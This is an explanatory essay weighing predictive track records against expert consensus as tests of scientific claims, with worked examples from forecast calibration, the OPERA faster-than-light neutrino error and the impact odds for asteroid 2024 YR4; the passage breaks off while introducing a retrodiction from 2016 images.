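# Predictive accuracy or expert consensus as the test of scientific evidence

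## What it means to test a claim by prediction or by expert agreement

People who cannot check a scientific claim for themselves have two common ways of judging it. They can look at how well the science behind it has predicted later observations, or at how many qualified experts accept the claim. Philosophers, statisticians and scientists disagree about how much weight each test deserves and whether one depends on the other.

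Suppose astronomers announce that they have calculated the orbit of a newly discovered asteroid and that it will hit the Earth in 2050. Peter Donis (2020) uses this example in *How Non-Scientists Should Evaluate Scientific Claims*, an article on the website Physics Forums. Hardly anyone who hears the announcement can repeat the calculation. Waiting until 2050 would settle the matter, but by then it would be too late to act. So a citizen has to decide now how far to believe the astronomers.

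The citizen could ask whether asteroids have been where astronomers predicted they would be on given dates, or whether other astronomers have examined this asteroid's orbit and nearly all expect an impact. Donis would start with the record of past predictions, while the philosopher Peter Vickers treats agreement among at least 95% of the relevant scientists as a mark of established fact.

### Predictions and how to grade them

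A *prediction*, or forecast, states what someone will observe, and the forecaster commits to it before knowing the result. "It will rain in Denver tomorrow" is a prediction.

A *retrodiction* is a statement about a past event whose traces nobody has yet found or examined. For example, someone might say that it rained in a certain town on 25 January 2003, and only then look for the weather records. The blog post *probability prediction and 24* (2006) treats a statement that there is a 70% chance it rained on that date as just as valid as a statement that there is a 70% chance of rain on 25 January 2006, which was then a couple of days away. The speaker does not know the answer in either case, and finding the old record might well take longer than waiting for the new date.

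*Accommodation* means fitting a theory to results that were already known when its author built it. If a man notices that it rained on the last three Mondays and proposes the rule that it rains on Mondays, his rule accommodates those three results. If it rains next Monday too, his rule has predicted that result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), predictivism is the view that a result confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Philosophers differ over what makes a result new. Some require that nobody knew of it when the theorist built the theory, while others require only that the theorist did not use it. On the looser standard, old rainfall records that the man never consulted could test his rule just as well as next Monday's weather could.

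One forecast rarely tells us much about how good a forecaster is. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one shows the forecast to be wrong. To judge the forecaster, we need a *predictive record*, which is a full list of the forecasts, including the misses, and their outcomes. A notebook with each evening's rain forecast and the next day's weather is a small predictive record, as long as no entries are removed. Weather services can build very large ones because, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out, they issue forecasts for years under more or less stable conditions.

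A user who has a record of forecasts and outcomes can check the forecaster's *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes how to do this for rain forecasts. The user takes all the days given a rain probability of about 30% and works out the proportion on which it rained, then does the same for the other stated probabilities and plots the proportions against the probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, so that, for example, it rains on about 30% of the 30% days. If it rains on only 20% of them, the user might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

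A good forecaster needs *sharpness* as well as calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated in the long run but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. "Tomorrow's high will be between 63 and 67°F" is sharper than "between 50 and 80°F" because it rules out more temperatures.

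Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a simulation that shows why a user needs both calibration and sharpness. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the day's outcome from a second bell curve, centred on that number and also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster, who knew the state of the atmosphere, forecast this second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state of the atmosphere and forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes every day, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2.

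The usual check of calibration is to record the percentile of the forecast curve at which each outcome fell, since a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should spread evenly over the percentiles. Both forecasters passed this check, and so did two others whose forecasts had errors built into them. But the climatological forecaster's curves were wider than the ideal forecaster's, with a standard deviation of 1.41 against 1. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that sharper (narrower) forecasts are better as long as they stay calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can always increase it by being overconfident, and the overconfidence can be detected only by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

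The same is true of asteroid forecasts. A forecast that an asteroid will pass within ten million kilometres of the Earth can be right in many cases where a forecast of its distance to the nearest hundred kilometres would be wrong, so the vaguer forecast's success is correspondingly weaker evidence.

### Agreement as evidence about evidence

*Consensus* is the agreement of a large majority of the qualified experts on a claim. If nine out of ten meteorologists who have studied tonight's charts expect rain, there is a consensus that it will rain. The charts are evidence about the weather. The fact that most experts find that evidence convincing is *second-order evidence*, or evidence about the evidence, which philosophers more often call higher-order evidence. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a detective whose assistant says that the evidence suggests the butler did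 it. The assistant is giving an opinion about what the existing fingerprints show, not reporting a new one. Dorst (2024), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes one common sense of the term as evidence about what opinions your evidence supports.

Philosophers disagree about how such evidence should affect belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* starts with the case of a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs people's reasoning without their feeling it, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers say she should now lose confidence, because it would be reckless to fly on. Others answer that her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, and that the gauges and maps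 support her conclusion as well as they did before. A citizen wondering about an asteroid is in a simpler position than Aisha, because they have no calculation of their own to weigh against the experts' view.

Counting experts also requires some care. If ten television presenters read out the same national bulletin, the viewer has heard one forecast, ten times. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, states the condition exactly. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Once a listener has taken X's belief into account, Y's belief adds support only if

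P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose expert X would accept hypothesis H with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. X's acceptance is then four times as likely if H is true as if it is false. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reaches a view independently, their both accepting H is sixteen times as likely if H is true. If Y simply copies X, the ratio stays at four. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 40% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. But Y can start from X's reasons and still add evidence by looking for flaws that X missed and finding none.

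### Truth, strength of evidence and trust

People arguing about the two tests often treat three questions as one: whether a claim is true, how strong the evidence for it is, and whom an outsider should trust.

Whether an asteroid will hit in 2050 depends on its path, not on what anyone believes. Even good evidence can point to the wrong answer. If a reliable forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, a woman who leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked was mistaken but not unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) distinguishes between the two.

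The strength of the evidence is how far the observations favour the claim over its rivals. This is separate from how likely the claim is. New observations might favour an impact over a miss by ten to one, but if the chance of an impact was one in a million beforehand, it is still only about one in a hundred thousand. The statistician Richard Royall makes a similar distinction. The blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), which raises doubts about his scheme, lists his questions as what to believe, how to act, and how to interpret a body of observations as evidence.

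Deciding how to act on an astronomer's prediction requires a good deal that astronomy can't supply. In the discussion below Donis's article, one reader took "authoritative" to mean that scientists may give orders, and imagined an astronomer obliging him to build a $50,000 shelter. Donis replied that accepting a statement of fact as authoritative does not mean obeying anyone. A citizen can believe that the asteroid is coming and still argue about who should pay for what.

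Finally, trust concerns people and institutions, and whom an outsider should trust depends on what the outsider knows. Two citizens with different information may reasonably trust different experts about where the asteroid will go, even though it has only one path.

Testing a claim by prediction is mainly meant to measure the strength of the evidence. If a computed orbit puts an asteroid at a certain point in the sky next Tuesday, and a telescope finds it there, the result supports that orbit over others that put the asteroid elsewhere. Testing a claim by expert agreement is meant to help outsiders decide whom to trust. Agreement indicates the strength of the evidence only to the extent that the experts have weighed that evidence well. Neither test can guarantee that a claim is true.

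The division between the two tests is not clean, because people also use predictive records to decide whom to trust. Astronomers' successes with other asteroids show that their methods work, but they are not direct evidence of where this one is going. They are therefore second-order evidence, as expert agreement is. A citizen who relies on astronomy's general record is judging the source, much like a citizen who relies on how many experts agree.

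### The layperson's problem

Goldman asks whether novices can justifiably judge which experts to believe without becoming experts themselves. A novice usually lacks some of the expert's evidence, cannot easily judge how well that evidence supports the conclusion, and has not heard most of the objections. Goldman lists five things a novice might use instead: the arguments the experts make in front of an audience, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. He thinks track records may be the best guide.

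Goldman's reason is that a statement only a specialist can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. His example is the statement that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only have guessed whether that was true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe on the day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such statements right must know something that other people do not, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. The novice can then also trust people whom the proven experts train or vouch for. Goldman admits that this often fails in practice. A juror listening to two rival expert witnesses, for example, cannot look up their records.

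Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can apply either test where they most need it. A car owner can see that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In public controversies, the parties dispute the record. Opponents of climate science say that someone has manipulated the temperature data, and economists and epidemiologists still disagree about what the COVID lockdowns achieved. Levy accepts that agreement among experts is evidence and that novices can easily find out about it. But dissenters attribute the agreement to groupthink, and because scientists always have to rely on one another, only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, so those who began by trusting the wrong sources will extend that misplaced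 trust.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is far more hopeful. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can assess the consensus of trustworthy experts, and works through global warming as an example. Levy agrees that a layperson can find the consensus, but they disagree about whether a layperson who doubts it can establish that it deserves the weight it is given. Levy's objection to track records is strongest where people dispute what counts as a success. It is much weaker for predictions of an eclipse or of an asteroid due on a stated date. He concedes that some records are easy to read, but replies that disputes over claims of that kind tend not to last.

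### Where the two tests part

The two tests usually give the same result. Specialists know their field's forecasts better than anyone else, and a long run of successful predictions is one of the things that lead them to agree. For example, both the record of past predictions and a poll of astronomers would support the forecast times of tomorrow's sunrise and next year's eclipses.

The dispute is about which test is basic. If expert agreement counts as evidence only because the experts have predicted accurately elsewhere, then predictive accuracy is the basic test. But someone has to judge what a theory predicted, and whether a failed prediction was due to the theory or to a faulty instrument. If only experts can judge that, an outsider who consults the record of predictions is already relying on them.

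The choice between the tests matters when they give different answers. A rule of thumb may forecast well although specialists reject the reasoning behind it, or specialists may stay united while their forecasts miss. The choice also matters when one test is unavailable, since a young field may have no record of predictions yet, and some claims concern events that left no trace. Even in the asteroid case, astronomers have a long record of forecasting close approaches but none of forecasting an impact decades ahead, so the citizen has to judge whether skill at the first carries over to the second.

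## The case for judging a claim by its predictive record

Donis starts from a citizen who wants to evaluate a scientific claim without relying on anyone. Nobody has the time or equipment to check everything. Donis mentions the raw data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which no ordinary person can inspect. Most people also lack the expertise to judge a technical dispute, even when they hear both sides. But they can't avoid judging, because they use the products of science every day and vote on policies that depend on it.

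Donis suggests that citizens ask what a field has predicted, how precisely, and whether the predictions came true. He suggests they also ask whether its scientists say openly how uncertain they are. If the record is good and the scientists, having resolved their uncertainties, make a definite and precise claim, he thinks citizens should take it very seriously. If either condition is not met, he advises them not to put much weight on the claim.

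Readers pressed Donis on the role of expert agreement in *Is Science an Authority?*, the article's forum thread, which ran until July 2020. He says there that a track record of accurate predictions, not consensus, should establish scientific claims. He also says that scientists deserve deference only when they can show such a record, and that many cannot, even when they are speaking about science. A non-scientist with a sound predictive record would deserve a hearing on the same terms.

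### The argument step by step

A forum member called hutchphd suggested seeking a second opinion instead. Donis answered that the citizen would then have to evaluate the second opinion, which is the same problem again. When hutchphd said that we rely on the claims that have survived the most research and scrutiny, Donis agreed that these claims usually have good predictive records. But he called research and scrutiny "just proxies" for the record, and saw no need for proxies when people can examine the record itself.

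Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Citizens who cannot check a scientific claim sometimes have to decide how far to believe it.
2. An expert's opinion gives them a reason to believe it only if there is some sign that the expert's methods lead to true results.
3. A long run of precise forecasts that came true is such a sign, because bad methods would rarely produce one.
4. Scrutiny and agreement are signs of reliability only because they usually accompany a run of this kind.
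5. Someone who can examine a thing directly has no need of a proxy for it.
6. An outsider can examine a field's record directly, by comparing what the field predicted with what happened.
7. So where a record exists, an outsider should judge the field's claims by it and can leave agreement aside.

The strongest part of the argument is the inference from successful forecasts to good methods. If a guess had a one in ten chance of predicting an asteroid's position correctly, ten correct guesses in a row would happen about once in ten billion attempts.

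The proxy argument is weaker. Let H be the claim, R the field's record and A the experts' agreement on H. Agreement is dispensable only if

P(H is true, given R and A) = P(H is true, given R).

This would hold if an outsider could learn nothing from agreement except that the field has a good record. But agreement is also evidence about the current claim, which the record of earlier claims doesn't cover. Suppose 5% of a field's definite announcements have turned out to rest on a calculation mistake. A second team repeats the latest calculation by a method that would expose such a mistake nine times out of ten, and finds nothing wrong. The chance of a mistake falls from 5% to about 0.5%, although the field's record is unchanged.

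Donis could reply that the record should include only claims that have passed such a check, but the citizen would still need to know that the new claim had passed it. Donis concedes this in his own example. When a forum member objected to subjecting himself to anyone else's authority, Donis asked him to imagine astronomers who had checked, double-checked and triple-checked their asteroid result. The proxy argument therefore works against anyone who offers agreement as a substitute for a record, but it doesn't show that agreement adds nothing to a record.

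### Popper's risky predictions and Lakatos's research programmes

Donis's emphasis on prediction has a long philosophical history. The best-known advocate of this view is Karl Popper, who wanted to know what separates science from pseudoscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that followers of Marx and Freud could adjust their explanations to fit any event, so nothing could count against their theories. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, predicted specific observations that might not have occurred. Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail.

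Popper did not think, however, that predictive success makes a theory probable. He accepted David Hume's argument that past observations give no logical support to conclusions about unobserved cases. In his view, a theory that survives its tests should be accepted only tentatively, until a later test refutes it. Critics such as Wesley Salmon objected that if success is no evidence that a theory is true, it is hard to see why anyone should accept the theory, even tentatively.

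Popper could tell the citizen with the asteroid that orbital mechanics is a science and that it has survived severe tests, but he could not tell them what they need to know, which is whether the asteroid will probably hit. Donis considers a definite prediction of an impact "highly likely to be valid" because astronomers' earlier forecasts came true. He is relying on induction, the inference from past cases to new ones, and offers no answer to Hume's objection to it. Most people who use forecasts would find that acceptable, since without induction no past record could guide a decision.

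Imre Lakatos developed Popper's approach by judging a series of theories instead of a single one. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of propositions that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when observations conflict with the core. The programme is theoretically progressive if each revision predicts a new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if researchers then find such facts. One programme supersedes another if it is more empirically progressive over the long run.

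Lakatos and Donis would therefore value the same forecasts differently. For Lakatos, the thousandth correct forecast of an asteroid's path does nothing to make celestial mechanics more progressive, because it contains no unexpected fact. Donis would count it as further evidence that astronomers can be relied on for such forecasts. A researcher choosing what to work on might care more about surprises, but a citizen who wants to know about 2050 has more use for a long record of correct but unsurprising forecasts.

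### Whether the standard is stricter and more objective

Predictive accuracy is a stricter test than expert consensus in one respect, because events can publicly show a forecast to be wrong. If astronomers say that an asteroid will pass at a stated distance on Tuesday and it doesn't, anyone can see that they were wrong. A survey in which 97% of a field's members endorse a claim doesn't expose them to such a test, because no later event can show that they didn't agree. Prediction is stricter only if the forecasts are precise and someone records the ones that fail.

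Prediction can be called the more objective test because an asteroid's position doesn't depend on which astronomers one asks, whereas a survey's result depends on who counts as an expert. But somebody still has to compare the forecast with a measurement and, as Donis himself insists, both have error bars. He dislikes calling scientific results "facts", because scientists build approximate models and compare them with data. Where the error bars are tiny compared with the gap between rival forecasts, everyone will score the result alike. Otherwise, someone has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a miss.

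### Faster-than-light neutrinos

Donis illustrates his question about presentation with an announcement that turned out to be wrong. OPERA was a particle detector in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva through 730 km of the Earth's crust. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. That is a lead of about 18 metres, over a distance the team had measured to within 20 centimetres.

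The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which covered possible faults in the equipment and method. The two combine as √(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds, so the lead was six standard deviations. If the team had allowed for every kind of error, chance would almost never produce a lead that large.

A citizen who asked about the record would have had good reason to doubt OPERA's result. Earlier searches had not established any violation of relativity's speed limit. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed it by about 25 parts in a million. The comparison was imperfect, because the star's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's.

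The scientists' presentation gave the same citizen a reason to wait. Adam and colleagues wrote that they would keep looking for unknown errors, and added that "we deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation". In its press release of 23 September, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, CERN asked for independent measurements and called a modification of Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation. Donis thinks this is how scientists should behave with a result they can't explain. They had made no definite claim about new physics, so the public had nothing yet to accept on their authority.

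The team's first recheck did not reveal the error. In October and November they timed 20 neutrinos from much shorter pulses, and the anomaly remained. But the signals still went through the same clock system, so the repeat, like the opinion of an expert who copies another, was not independent confirmation.

From December the team re-examined the timing equipment and found a poorly connected optical cable. It carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock underground. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics registered each signal about 73 nanoseconds late. The underground clock therefore ran behind, and neutrinos appeared to arrive earlier than they had. A second fault, in an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly offset this error. After the team corrected for both faults, the neutrinos' lead over light shrank to 6.5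 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

Meanwhile ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos and found no sign that they had travelled faster than light. By June 2012, four experiments there, including OPERA, had measured travel times consistent with the speed of light.

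The episode supports Donis's advice but also shows how much that advice depends on the word "openly". The team was rightly cautious in words, but the loose cable shifted the result by roughly ten times the stated systematic uncertainty, so an outsider who looked only at the error bars would have been badly misled. The public also heard less careful versions of the story. Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result* recalls that the result made headlines worldwide because it seemed to contradict Einstein. News of the cable came out in February 2012 through what the physicist Matt Strassler described on his blog as rumours and an initial report. CERN took much of the bad press, although OPERA was not its experiment.

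In the forum, hutchphd objected that people would fight over what counts as "due attention" to uncertainty, and that opponents of a finding could use any admitted doubt against it. Donis answered that concealing doubt would be worse. In his view, the public distrusts scientists partly because they have presented preliminary research as settled and then had to withdraw it. Admitting doubt is good advice for scientists, but it doesn't tell a citizen how to distinguish honest caution from a show of modesty. The predictive record can help when scientists state their uncertainty in numbers, because someone can then check their calibration over many claims, though not from a single announcement.

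### Donis's three cases for public policy

When a reader asked how laypeople could know which science to listen to, Donis replied that they should have no opinion unless they need one, for example because a public decision depends on it. He then distinguished three situations.

If scientists have a solid predictive record that stands up to scrutiny, citizens should take them seriously. Asteroid orbits are his example.

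Donis concludes that science can't offer useful guidance, and that people must decide on other grounds, if scientists have no significant predictive record or have one that doesn't stand up to scrutiny. His example is global poverty, where he thinks nobody has a good record of predicting what will help. Even if science has nothing to offer without a good record, he has combined two very different conditions. Repeated failed forecasts give outsiders evidence against a field's methods, whereas a lack of forecasts gives them no evidence either way.

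The hardest case is when several scientific communities disagree and none has a predictive record good enough to settle the matter. Donis offers no general rule for this case and expects governments to choose on grounds other than scientific merit. He cites the United States' cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in the 1990s, and Europe's decision to fund the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists disagreed about string theory, a proposed account of the most basic constituents of matter, and about whether particle physics was taking money that other branches of physics needed more.

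The example fits only in part. String theorists and their critics disagree about nature, and a decisive prediction could in principle settle their dispute. But a particle physicist and a solid-state physicist competing for a grant may agree on every prediction either makes. They disagree about which questions are worth funding, and a government could not decide that from even the best predictive record.

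### Can outsiders read a record?

The forum member jack action pointed out that Donis had excused citizens from checking science because they lack the time and knowledge, and had then given them a task that requires both. Another member, anorlunda, thought the public was no better equipped to judge track records than to judge the claims themselves. Donis agreed that people need information to read a record, but said this information is much easier to understand because they need to know only what scientists predicted and what happened, not how the theory works.

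This reply succeeds on the question of understanding, since someone who couldn't calculate an orbit can see that an asteroid passed where astronomers said it would. But it leaves open who should supply the list. Donis would like journalists to keep score of scientists' predictions but has seen no sign that they do. He advises readers to look beyond the news to the original paper, but admits that laypeople often can't easily find a track record there because scientists write papers for other experts. He therefore wants scientists to summarize the record for the public. Scientists would then be grading their own work, and outsiders who relied on the summary would have to trust them to have included the failed predictions.

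Even asteroid forecasts can reach the public in a misleading form. A Scientific American column describes headlines reporting that NASA said an asteroid could hit the Earth on Valentine's Day 2046, although the odds were low and likely to fall. The column complains that every new asteroid with some chance of impact sets off alarm in the press, followed by a retraction. Scientific American's *How Can We Know If an Asteroid Will Hit Earth?* describes a similar case, the asteroid 2024 YR4, which for a while had a several percent chance of hitting the Earth. By the end of February 2025, further observations had essentially ruled out an impact.

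Astronomers had given each of these impacts only a small chance, but somebody who read only the headlines might count each one as a failed prediction of disaster. Boslough (2026), in *Preventing and Correcting Spread of Misinformation About Near-Earth Objects*, warns that media coverage of the subject is prone to misinformation and urges scientists not to ignore the problem. So a predictive record may be simple to read once someone has compiled it fairly, but most people never see such a record.

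### Who decides what counts as a hit?

Donis ran into this difficulty when a forum member called Vanadium 50 asked him about comments on bird flu that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had made in 2005. The Guardian had reported that 150 to 200 million people could die, a figure scaled up from the 1918 influenza pandemic. New Scientist had reported that 1.5 billion could die if the virus mutated into a deadlier and more contagious strain. Vanadium 50 added that the magazine had supplied the "more deadly" part and that the underlying scientific paper did not discuss outcomes.

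Donis said that he could not properly assess the case because the paper was behind a paywall, but he still called the track record of such predictions poor and gave these as an example. The predictions described what could happen if a pandemic began. No bird flu pandemic had followed by 2020, so the death tolls were neither right nor wrong. Donis, an intelligent reader who favoured the predictive test, had counted untested predictions as failures.

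The OPERA result raises the same problem in physics. In September 2011, a scorekeeper who relied only on the numbers would have recorded a six-sigma failure for relativity. Physicists held off on rejecting the theory because they suspected a measurement error, and they needed expert knowledge to know where to look for it. This is a serious objection to the idea that outsiders can use a predictive record without relying on experts.

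It does not, however, make the record a form of agreement. The physicists were suspicious, but further measurements settled the question, and these could have proved them wrong. Forecasters can also leave less room for argument by stating beforehand what they expect, under what conditions, and how far off a result must be to count as a miss. Donis is right that outsiders can compare predictions with results when forecasters have done this, but otherwise outsiders need an expert's help to score the record.

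### Consensus and the choice of tests

Finally, hutchphd objected that Donis assumed the data needed to test a prediction already exist. Often they exist only because scientists first agreed that an experiment was worth building. The searches for gravitational waves and for the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had predicted decades earlier, both needed such agreement.

Donis accepted this, and said that consensus rightly affects which research people do and which ideas get scrutiny. He suggested that its influence has grown with government funding. He said that in the mid-nineteenth century, a scientist only had to convince a private patron, who was often the scientist himself.

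He draws a good distinction between choosing a test and determining its result. Agreement among scientists may get a detector built, but it can't make the predicted particle appear. The reply therefore supports using existing records, but it is less helpful for ideas that have none, since a theory may lack a record only because nobody would pay to test it. An outsider who counts every missing record against a theory will then be following the consensus of the funding committees, perhaps without knowing it.

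## How asteroid forecasts are made and checked

Asteroid orbits are Donis's example of a solid predictive record. Astronomers forecast an asteroid's path by measuring its positions in the sky, fitting an orbit to them and calculating where the orbit leads. They can check the forecast by finding the asteroid again later and, rarely, by watching it hit something.

### From sky positions to an orbit

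A telescope image shows the direction of an asteroid but not its distance. Astronomers measure the direction by comparing the asteroid's place in the image with stars whose positions they already know, so each measurement gives them two angles and a time. They state the errors in the angles in arcseconds. One arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, about the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away.

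It takes six numbers to describe an orbit, for example three for the asteroid's position at a given moment and three for its velocity. Three measurements, with two angles each, could in principle fix all six. But every measurement is slightly wrong, so astronomers collect as many as they can and look for the orbit that fits them best overall. For each trial orbit, a computer works out where the asteroid should have appeared at the time of every measurement and adds up the squared misfits:

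Q = sum of [(measured angle − calculated angle) / expected error]²

The best-fit, or least-squares, orbit is the one with the smallest Q. Dividing by the expected error gives a careful measurement more influence than a rough one.

Many other orbits fit the measurements almost as well, and any of them could be the true one. Dimare, Del Vigna and colleagues (2020), in *Use of the Semilinear Method to predict the Impact Corridor on Ground*, explain how astronomers describe this uncertainty. They spread probability over the possible orbits as a bell curve in six dimensions, centred on the best fit x₀. Orbits with the same probability density lie on the surface of an ellipsoid:

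(x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀) = k²

Here x stands for the six numbers that describe an orbit. The least-squares fit produces the matrix C, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as x moves away from x₀ in each direction. A larger k gives a larger ellipsoid, which contains more of the probability.

A small uncertainty in an asteroid's orbit can become a large uncertainty in its later position. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, in December 2024. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) use 91 days of observations to calculate the average of its least and greatest distances from the Sun as 376 million km, to within about 400 km. Kepler's third law links this average to the time an orbit takes, so an error of 400 km would put the asteroid's four-year period off by about 200 seconds. Near the Earth, the asteroid travels about 7,600 km in that time. The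 uncertainty in its position therefore grows with every orbit, mostly along the asteroid's path.

### From an orbit to a chance of impact

To forecast an encounter, a computer projects the possible orbits forward in small time steps, recalculating the pull of the Sun, the planets and the Moon at each step. Gravity accounts for nearly all of an asteroid's motion, but sunlight has a small effect too. The surface of a rotating asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives the energy off as heat a little later, after it has turned to face another direction. The departing heat gives the asteroid a slight push, called the Yarkovsky effect, which slowly speeds it up or slows it down along its orbit, depending on which way it spins.

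In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) allow for a push that would typically accelerate the asteroid about a trillionth as much as gravity accelerates a falling stone. Allowing for this push adds only 5% to the uncertainty of their forecast for 2032. The push can matter much more over several decades, because the displacement it causes grows roughly with the square of the time.

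Astronomers describe the encounter on a plane through the Earth's centre, at right angles to the direction from which the asteroid approaches. Each possible orbit crosses this plane at one point, and the points form a patch that is often nearly a line. A disc on the plane represents the Earth. It is somewhat wider than the real Earth because gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. The chance of an impact is the share of the probability that falls on the disc. Dimare and colleagues point out that this share can be well above zero even when the best-fit orbit misses.

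If the patch is nearly a line, a single coordinate along it is enough. Let m be the best estimate of that coordinate and s its standard deviation, and suppose that an impact requires a value between a and b. Then

P(impact) = Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

### Ruling out an impact on the Moon

2024 YR4 will pass the Earth and the Moon on 22 December 2032. By the spring of 2025 astronomers had ruled out an impact on the Earth but not on the Moon, and the asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground until 2028. Their best estimate of the encounter coordinate was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. For the asteroid to hit the Moon, the coordinate had to lie between −260,500 and −257,870 km. Those limits are 0.370 and 0.484 standard deviations above the best estimate,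 so

P(lunar impact) = Φ(0.484) − Φ(0.370) ≈ 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042,

or about 4.2%.

On 18 and 26 February 2026, de Wit and colleagues observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope, which could still detect it. The old orbit predicted the asteroid's position in the sky with a standard deviation of 0.7 arcseconds, and the team found it 0.5 standard deviations from the predicted position. If the asteroid had been on course for the Moon, it would have appeared about 22 pixels from where it did, and the team could measure its position to within two pixels.

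The new orbit gives an encounter coordinate of −280,610 ± 720 km. This coordinate differs from the old estimate by 11,610 km, again half the old standard deviation. The nearest value that would mean a lunar impact is now 20,110 km from the new estimate, or about 28 of the new standard deviations. The team forecasts that the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 ± 800 km.

If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 28σ is practically impossible, but error bars cover only the errors somebody has thought of, and the OPERA team's did not account for a loose cable. Three groups within the Webb team measured the positions by different methods and agreed to about 0.05 arcseconds, which is more reassuring. The images were difficult to measure because Webb was following the asteroid, so the stars appeared as streaks and each group had to decide where the middle of a streak was.

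Finding the asteroid near its predicted place was a test of the old orbit, but not a severe one. An asteroid will turn up within 0.5σ of its predicted place about 38% of the time if the error bars are right, and more often if they are too wide. It would take many such comparisons to show that astronomers' error bars are well calibrated.

### Why the chance of hitting the Earth rose and then collapsed

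In the first weeks after its discovery, 2024 YR4 also had some chance of hitting the Earth. That chance passed 1% by 27 January 2025, peaked at 3.1% and was below 1% again on 20 February. Forecasts can rise and fall like this even when nobody has made a mistake.

Imagine an asteroid that will pass 100,000 km from the Earth's centre, and treat the Earth as a target 13,000 km wide. Suppose that the astronomers' best estimate is exactly right from the beginning, and that new observations only reduce the uncertainty around it. The chance of impact then changes as follows:

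| Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 300,000 km | 1.6% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

At first, the asteroid's possible paths cover such a long stretch of space that the Earth takes up very little of it. As the stretch gets shorter, the Earth takes up more of it and the chance of impact rises. If the asteroid is going to miss, the stretch eventually becomes too short to reach the Earth, and the chance drops sharply. For an asteroid that is going to hit, the chance keeps rising to 100%.

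The 3.1% chance of impact reflected how much the observations up to then could rule out. If astronomers' probabilities are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss.

### The asteroid in the 2016 images

Astronomers can also calculate an orbit backwards in time. Deen and Lam calculated where 2024 YR4 should have been in 2016, when it last came fairly near the Earth, and looked for it in images that other astronomers had taken that year for other purposes. This was a retrodiction, since nobody had yet found the asteroid in those images.

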